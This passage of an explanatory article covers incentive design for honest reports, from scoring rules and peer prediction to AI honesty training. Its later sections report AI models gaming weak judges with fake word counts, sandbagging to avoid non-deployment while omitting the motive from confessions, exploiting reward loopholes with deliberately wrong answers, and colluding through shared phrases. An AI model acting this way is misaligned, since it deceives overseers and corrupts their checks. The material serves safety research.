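| 0.25 | 0.25 (rejected) | 0.25 (rejected) |
| 0.35 | 0.60 (approved) | 0.35 (rejected) |
| 0.55 | 0.60 (approved) | 0.55 (rejected) |
| 0.65 | 0.65 (approved) | 0.90 (approved) |
| 0.95 | 0.95 (approved) | 0.95 (approved) |

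With other strictly proper scores, the decision-maker should set the bar at the report where an agent with a belief of 0.6 would lose exactly as much expected score by exaggerating as approval is worth. This requires knowing the scoring rule and the value of approval, but not how beliefs are distributed. The method fails if approval is worth more than the expected score an agent with a belief of 0.6 would lose by reporting 1, which is 0.16 under the quadratic score, because some agents with beliefs below 0.6 would then gain by reporting 1.

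The higher bar gives correct decisions but not honest reports. Every agent with a belief between 0.6 and 0.9 reports 0.9, so an insurer could not tell their projects apart when pricing the risks. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that when the score is fixed, no approval rule can both sort agents perfectly and keep all their reports honest. Boutilier's remedy would achieve both here, with a charge of 0.09 for approval and a bar at 0.6.

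### A forecast that changes the event

If a newspaper predicts that a bank will collapse, readers may withdraw their money and bring the collapse about. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, count such a forecast as honest if it equals the forecaster's belief after she has published it. Suppose that a forecast of *r* makes the probability of a bank run 0.2 + 0.6*r*. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.5, but it has the highest expected loss:

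| Forecast | Probability of a run after the forecast | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

A forecast of 0 or 1 misses the resulting probability by 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the expected loss. But it makes the outcome easier to predict, which cuts the unavoidable part of the loss, *p*(1 − *p*), from 0.25 to 0.16. Calming depositors and causing a panic give the same score, so the forecaster is indifferent between them.

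Oesterheld and colleagues show that every strictly proper rule fails in some case of this kind, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent. In their simulations with a version of the Brier score, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

For yes-or-no events, a suitable rule can provably bring the best forecast as close to self-consistency as desired if the forecast's influence is bounded. Unless the best forecast is 0 or 1, its error equals the influence (0.6 in the bank example) times *G*′(*r*)/*G*″(*r*). Choosing *G*(*r*) = e^(*kr*) makes that ratio 1/*k*, so with *k* = 30 the best forecast is 0.55, the resulting probability is 0.53, and the error is 0.02. However, a small error near 1 then lowers the expected score about ten trillion times as much as the same error near 0, so forecasters of unlikely events would have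 almost no reason to be careful. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

The problem arises because the forecaster takes her own influence into account. If she only set each new forecast to the probability that her last one produced, she would move from 0.9 to 0.74, 0.64 and 0.59, and eventually settle at 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues find that several learning procedures of this kind, as well as prediction markets, lead to forecasts that are self-consistent or nearly so.

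If a forecast matters only because somebody acts on it, the decision-maker can ask for a separate forecast for each possible action, but this lets the forecaster influence the choice. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson 2024) gives an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm in which action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.25. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker chooses A, and the forecaster's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If she claims that A has only a 0.2 chance, the decision-maker chooses B, whose result is easier to predict, and her expected score rises to −0.56. One known remedy is for decision-makers to choose every action with some probability, but few would commit to taking a disastrous action even occasionally.

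Hudson proposes rewarding each of several forecasters with her own score minus the average of the others' scores. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the decision-maker towards a predictable action, because that raises her rivals' scores too. Suppose a rival honestly gives action A a 0.5 chance of success, and the decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast for each action. A forecaster who gives A a 0.2 chance can no longer stop the decision-maker from choosing it. Her expected score is −0.92 and her rival's is −0.69, a net loss to her of about 0.22.

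Hudson proves that in equilibrium the decision-maker chooses the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. The proof requires at least two forecasters who know the same true probabilities, and a suitable decision rule such as the one above. Forecasters have no reason to lie about rejected actions, but they have little reason to be exact, since nobody observes what those actions would have done. In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, small neural networks trained on ordinary scores learned to steer the decision-maker's choice, and its results stopped improving. Networks trained on the zero-sum score kept improving both their forecasts and the decisions. The theory does not yet cover forecasters with different information, which is the usual reason for consulting more than one.

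### Beliefs that nobody can check

No later event can test a diner's opinion of a restaurant. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) uses another person's report in place of such an event, an approach called *peer prediction*. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) have since applied it to language models' answers to questions too hard for supervisors to check.

Suppose people have a good meal at a new restaurant with probability 0.8. Because a good meal is evidence of a good kitchen, a diner who had one puts the probability that another diner will say "good" at 0.85, but after a bad meal she puts it at 0.6. Paying the two diners for agreeing would make her lie about a bad meal, since "good" would match the other report 60% of the time and "bad" only 40%.

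Miller and colleagues instead treat her report as a forecast of the other diner's report, and score that forecast with a proper rule. If she says "good", the system enters a forecast of 0.85 that the other diner will say "good", and if she says "bad", it enters 0.6. With the Brier score, assuming that the other diner is honest, she faces the following:

| Her meal | Her report | Chance of agreement | Expected loss of the implied forecast |
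|---|---|---|---|
| Good | "Good" | 0.85 | 0.1275 |
| Good | "Bad" | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Bad | "Good" | 0.60 | 0.3025 |
| Bad | "Bad" | 0.40 | 0.24 |

A diner now does best by reporting honestly after either meal, as long as others do too. But the system has to know the two probabilities, and the diners have to agree on them. Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson (2013) point out in *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* that the system usually needs a history of earlier reports to estimate these probabilities, which a new system doesn't have.

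Honesty is also not the only equilibrium. If everyone says "good" regardless of the meal, the implied forecast of 0.85 is always scored against a report of "good", and each diner loses only 0.0225. A diner who said "bad" instead would lose 0.16, so she has no reason to switch. Diners do better in this equilibrium, which conveys no information, than under honest reporting, where they lose 0.15 on average. An uninformative equilibrium always exists because the system compares reports only with one another.

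In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues tested which equilibrium people choose. They recruited 1,988 people online for 861 games. In each round, a player privately received either M&M's or gummy bears, drawn from a house whose mix was unknown, and then claimed to have received one or the other. In three-player games, matching another player's claim of M&M's earned $1.50 and matching a claim of gummy bears earned $1.20, while players would have earned an average of $0.91 if everyone had been honest. Over 20 rounds, the share of games in which all three players always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%, while about 5% ended in the honest equilibrium.

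The researchers then tried four-player payment rules under which unanimous claims either paid badly or were no longer an equilibrium. These rules discouraged unanimity, but players did not settle on honesty in any game. When people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, two thirds were honest throughout.

Fixed groups and a visible history of claims made coordination easier than it would be among strangers reviewing a restaurant once. The flat-pay players also had nobody to coordinate with, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the payment rule. Telling the truth about a sweet takes no effort, and Gao and colleagues suggest peer prediction may be more useful where honesty takes work. Carvalho and colleagues found, for example, that reviewers rewarded for agreeing with one another gave more accurate reviews than those without such incentives.

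### Making empty agreement pay less

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) asks respondents for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted, and a second score rewards accurate predictions. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Suppose a diner who had a bad meal expects 40% of diners to say "bad". She also expects diners who had bad meals to predict 40% and those who had good meals to predict 15%, which makes the average prediction 25%. She therefore expects "bad" to be more common than predicted and "good" to be less common, so she does best to say "bad" even though she expects to be in the minority.

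With the truth serum, the designer no longer needs to know the probabilities, but the original version needs a large group and an extra question. Honesty is still only an equilibrium, although a unanimous answer that everybody predicted earns nothing for being surprisingly common. Gao and colleagues cite a survey in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices under the truth serum than in a control group.

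Other methods give each person several similar questions. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) describe one, called correlated agreement, in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*. In its simplest form, a reviewer gains a point if her answer matches a peer's answer to the same question, and loses a point if it matches the peer's answer to a different one. Suppose she has a bad meal. If she says "bad", she matches an honest peer's review of the same restaurant with probability 0.4 and the peer's review of an unrelated one with probability 0.2, so she gains 0.2 points on average. If she says "good", the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.8, so she loses 0.2 points on average. If everyone always says "good", each reviewer gains one point and loses one, for a score of zero, whereas honest reviewers average 0.08.

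These guarantees apply to average scores, but many people care about something else, such as passing a threshold for a bonus. For example, a method called the peer truth serum gives more points for matching on rare answers. With the restaurant's figures, two matching reports of "bad" earn 5 points and two of "good" earn 1.25. Honesty averages 1.25 points and always saying "bad" averages 1. But a reviewer who needs 5 points for a bonus does better by always saying "bad", because it raises the chance of earning 5 points from 8% to 20%.

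Zhang and colleagues therefore require honesty to be *stochastically dominant*, meaning that if the peer is honest, honesty gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy. Anyone who prefers higher scores then does best by being honest, whatever her attitude to risk. Converting scores into lottery tickets achieves this but adds so much luck that pay no longer closely reflects the quality of the work. For questions with two possible answers, Zhang and colleagues propose fixing in advance how often each answer may appear. If a reviewer says "good" too often, the system randomly changes some of those answers before paying for agreement, so she gains nothing by favouring the popular answer.

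*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that plain agreement can work when people rank items instead of labelling them. The method pays a reviewer for every pair of items that she and a peer put in the same order. Agreement failed for the restaurant because "good" was the more likely answer even after a bad meal. If nothing distinguishes two items beforehand, neither order is more likely, so a reviewer who prefers one item should expect her peer to prefer it too. Honesty is then stochastically dominant when her peer is honest, provided that each reviewer's impressions are more likely to match the true order of two items than to reverse it.

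The condition fails if reviewers already expect a famous author's paper to come first. Reviewers could also agree on every pair by ranking papers alphabetically, and the stronger result that honesty pays best assumes they cannot use the papers' labels to coordinate. Chen and colleagues tested the payments on simulated rankings and real rankings of sushi. These tests show how the scores behave, but not whether paid reviewers would be honest.

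## Can the same incentives make AI systems honest?

A language model has no use for money, so a developer who wants honest answers needs a substitute for payment, usually *reinforcement learning*. The model writes many answers, a program or a second model gives each one a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model to write highly rewarded answers more often. Test scores have a similar but slower effect, because developers keep the versions and methods that score well. A proof that honesty gets the highest reward therefore shows which behaviour training favours, but the model may still behave differently, as did the students who overbid in second-price auctions.

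### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks listed in their preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), use this kind of grading.

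The effect shows up in two OpenAI models that Kalai and colleagues ran on 4,326 short factual questions:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Points per 100 questions, errors cost nothing | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Points per 100 questions, errors cost 1 point | −4.8 | −56.2 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini wins, although it gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong.

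The remedy is to deduct *L* points for an error. A guess then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make guessing worthwhile only when the model is more than *t* confident, the test should set

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. At 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3, though the preprint gives 2. Some school and university entrance exams have long deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, so that the same model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. When instructed to make its best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%.

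However, stating the penalty did not lead models to use the best strategy. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave the same questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

Models also often guess when nobody mentions a score. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) took 142 factual questions and removed a detail needed to answer each one. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time and answered the rest, and 52% of those answers were wrong. Across the complete and incomplete questions, three quarters of wrong answers had no hedge such as "I think". These results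 are consistent with grading that rewards guessing, but the experiment did not vary how the models were graded, so it cannot show the cause.

Grading is only part of the explanation. Kalai and colleagues also show that a model trained purely to predict text will invent facts that follow no learnable pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, it should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training can reduce these errors, but doing so by teaching the model to abstain usually lowers its accuracy score.

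### Rewarding calibrated confidence

An abstention reveals only that a model's confidence is below some threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead train models to state a confidence *q* with every answer, and subtract the Brier loss from the usual point for being correct. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

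*p* − (*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The model does best by stating *q* = *p*, which earns *p*². Since *p*² grows with *p*, it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

That second incentive is easy to lose. The table shows the expected reward for an honestly stated confidence under three rules:

| Chance that the answer is right | Brier score alone | Correctness plus Brier score | Correctness plus logarithmic score |
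|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

If an AI system is rewarded by the Brier score alone, it can get the best possible score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it. Adding one point for a correct answer removes this incentive under the Brier score but not under the logarithmic score, whose losses are too large for one point to offset. With the logarithmic score plus one point, a knowingly false answer given with zero confidence scores higher on average than an honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

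These loopholes do affect training in practice. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero. In a toy task, where the model could predict the next draw from a random process or give an invalid answer, training with the logarithmic version also drove accuracy to zero, while accuracy was 34.4% with the Brier version. The logarithmic version did not cause this problem on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. But Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, later saw it on ordinary datasets with a smaller model. On HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs removed, accuracy was 20% on the easiest questions and 2% on the hardest, compared with 63% and 21% after training for correctness alone. On a set of difficult mathematics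 problems, accuracy was almost zero. Some responses were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0.

Tan and colleagues also prove that the confidence reward and the penalty for guessing belong to one family. Stating a confidence of *q* amounts to answering at every threshold below *q* and abstaining at every threshold above it. We can score each of those choices with the penalty *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, then average the scores, giving threshold *t* a weight of 2(1 − *t*). A correct answer then earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*², which is the reward that Damani and colleagues use.

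They tested it by measuring *calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, after sorting answers into bands by confidence. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have since rerun the method independently, training on mathematics. In each cell below, the first figure is for training on correctness alone and the second is for training with the confidence reward:

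| Study | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 63.0%, 62.1% | 0.37, 0.03 | 0.46, 0.21 |
| Damani and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B | 61.7%, 61.3% | 0.38, 0.09 | 0.48, 0.20 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 62.7%, 61.8% | 0.36, 0.23 | 0.29, 0.17 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9%, 54.8% | 0.40, 0.22 | 0.50, 0.20 |
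| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | 66.6%, 66.0% | 0.32, 0.16 | 0.48, 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B | 59.5%, 52.1% | 0.35, 0.29 | 0.53, 0.28 |

Calibration improved every time, usually with a small drop in accuracy, though the Llama model's accuracy fell seven points. The remaining error is large on new tasks, and all of these models are far smaller than the leading ones.

A model that is right 62% of the time could be well calibrated by stating 62% confidence in every answer, but that would not show which answers to trust. Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how often a correct answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one. On HotpotQA the figure was 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the stated confidence gives some limited help in telling correct answers from wrong ones.

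### When nobody can check the answer

These rewards all need a correct answer to score against. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described what can go wrong without one and called the problem *eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its owners watch through a camera, which a thief could fool by putting a picture of the diamond in front of it. The system may have worked out that the diamond is gone even though the video looks normal. Suppose the owners train it to answer "Is the diamond still there?" and reward the answers they believe. It can earn that reward by reporting what it has worked out, or by predicting what a person watching the video would think. Both approaches score equally well when people judge correctly, but the prediction scores better when people are fooled. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered a long series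 of training strategies and could describe a way for each to fail.

Peer prediction might get around the mistaken judge, because it scores reports against one another. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have a small language model, the "expert", estimate the probability of one model's answer *b*, first without and then with another model's answer *a* in view. The model that wrote *a* earns

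log P(*b* | *a*) − log P(*b*),

added up over all the other answers and experts. If reading *a* raises the expert's probability for *b* from 0.2 to 0.5, the writer of *a* gains 0.92 points. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the writer loses 0.69. The idea is that someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will slip, whereas a person who slipped gives little help in predicting the right solution. The expert does not have to know which answer is true.

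Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, which earlier training had made deceptive, to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This restored most of its lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Rewards from an ordinary judge model worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. The two methods differed most when used to tell honest models from deceptive ones. Judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction became more reliable as the size gap grew, including when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger.

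The theory behind the method assumes that all the models and experts share a prior. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average reward. Qiu and colleagues prove that this holds approximately when priors differ, if the pool of models is large and varied enough. Giving the same answer to everything, which was well rewarded in the restaurant example, earns no reward here because it does not help the expert predict anything.

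Collusion is an unsolved problem. Several models could end their answers with the same odd phrase and change the phrase for each question. The expert cannot foresee the phrase, but after seeing it in one answer, the expert can predict it in the others, so all the models score well for reasons unrelated to the truth. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that each model's report depends only on its own private answer. Copies of one model might coordinate like this without communicating. Models trained on similar data also share misconceptions, and a shared misconception helps predict other models' answers even though it is false.

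OpenAI has tried a different approach, which leaves the main answer unchanged and asks the model for a second report about it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that finishes a task and then lists what the task required and whether it complied. A judge rewards this "confession" only for honesty, and admitting to cheating does not reduce the reward for the task itself.

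The argument compares the incentive to cheat on a task with the incentive to lie about it afterwards. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance, so the task reward favours the trick. Suppose also that denying the trick would fool the confession judge half of the time. Admitting it then earns a higher expected reward as long as the judge can verify the admission more than half of the time. This should be easy, because the model can point to exactly what it did.

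Barak and colleagues tested this with a deliberately weak judge for both rewards. The model had to write letters with a set number of words in each sentence. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have twelve words. As training went on, the judge got worse at spotting violations in the letters, but the model's confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its violations.

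In later tests on other kinds of misbehaviour, training generally made models more likely to admit what they had done. The exception was a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model reads that its developers will not deploy it if it scores above 50%. Confessions got worse in that test. In most of these cases the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to stay under the limit. This omission is serious because the motive distinguishes sandbagging from an ordinary mistake. The two-gamble argument may explain why models leave it out. A judge can check a word count once someone points to it, but has little to check a stated motive against, so a model may lose no reward by omitting it.

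*Debate* relies on an opponent to expose what the judge would miss. In the version that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers and a person rewards the more convincing one. If lies are harder to defend than to refute, honesty is the winning strategy for both models. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found the same year that debate clearly improved on a judge working alone mainly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. A dishonest debater may also hide a flaw in an argument too long for its opponent to search. In 2025 Irving and others designed a protocol that prevents this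 if the honest argument does not depend on very precise probabilities.

### From the reward to the behaviour

A bidder knows what a painting is worth to her, but a language model may have no settled belief to report. Damani and colleagues tested for this by comparing their model's confidence in competing answers to the same question. Only one answer can be right, so the figures should add up to no more than 1. The totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on unfamiliar kinds of question. A defender of the method can reply that the model needs no prior belief, because the reward can teach it to estimate how often it is right. Its confidence would then be useful, whether or not "honest" is the right word for it. Confessions depend more on self-knowledge, and Barak and colleagues find that confessions fail more often when the model was confused about the task than when it broke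 the rules on purpose.

Training may also fail to find the behaviour that earns the most reward. The logarithmic reward favoured deliberately wrong answers to many HotpotQA questions, but the model Damani and colleagues trained with it kept trying to answer correctly. Training can also miss honest effort when that would earn the most. One reward that Tan and colleagues prove safe from such gaming still left accuracy on the easier problems of their hard mathematics set at 33%, compared with 53% after training for correctness alone. Barak and colleagues expect training to produce honesty because it is "the path of least resistance", easier to find than an elaborate lie, though they do not claim that their judge is impossible to fool. The word-count experiment supports them, but only for an offence that was simple to describe and check.

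Finally, the model receives no rewards once training ends and people start using it. On unfamiliar tasks, the first model in the table above had a calibration error of 0.21. This was seven times its error on HotpotQA but still below the untrained model's 0.40 on the same tasks, so some of what it learned carried over. Barak and colleagues propose to narrow such gaps by rewarding confessions throughout training. Their judge needs no answer key, so developers could use the method beyond staged safety tests, where a model might learn to be honest only in situations that look like tests. When they wrote in January 2026, they had not yet tried this at a larger scale.
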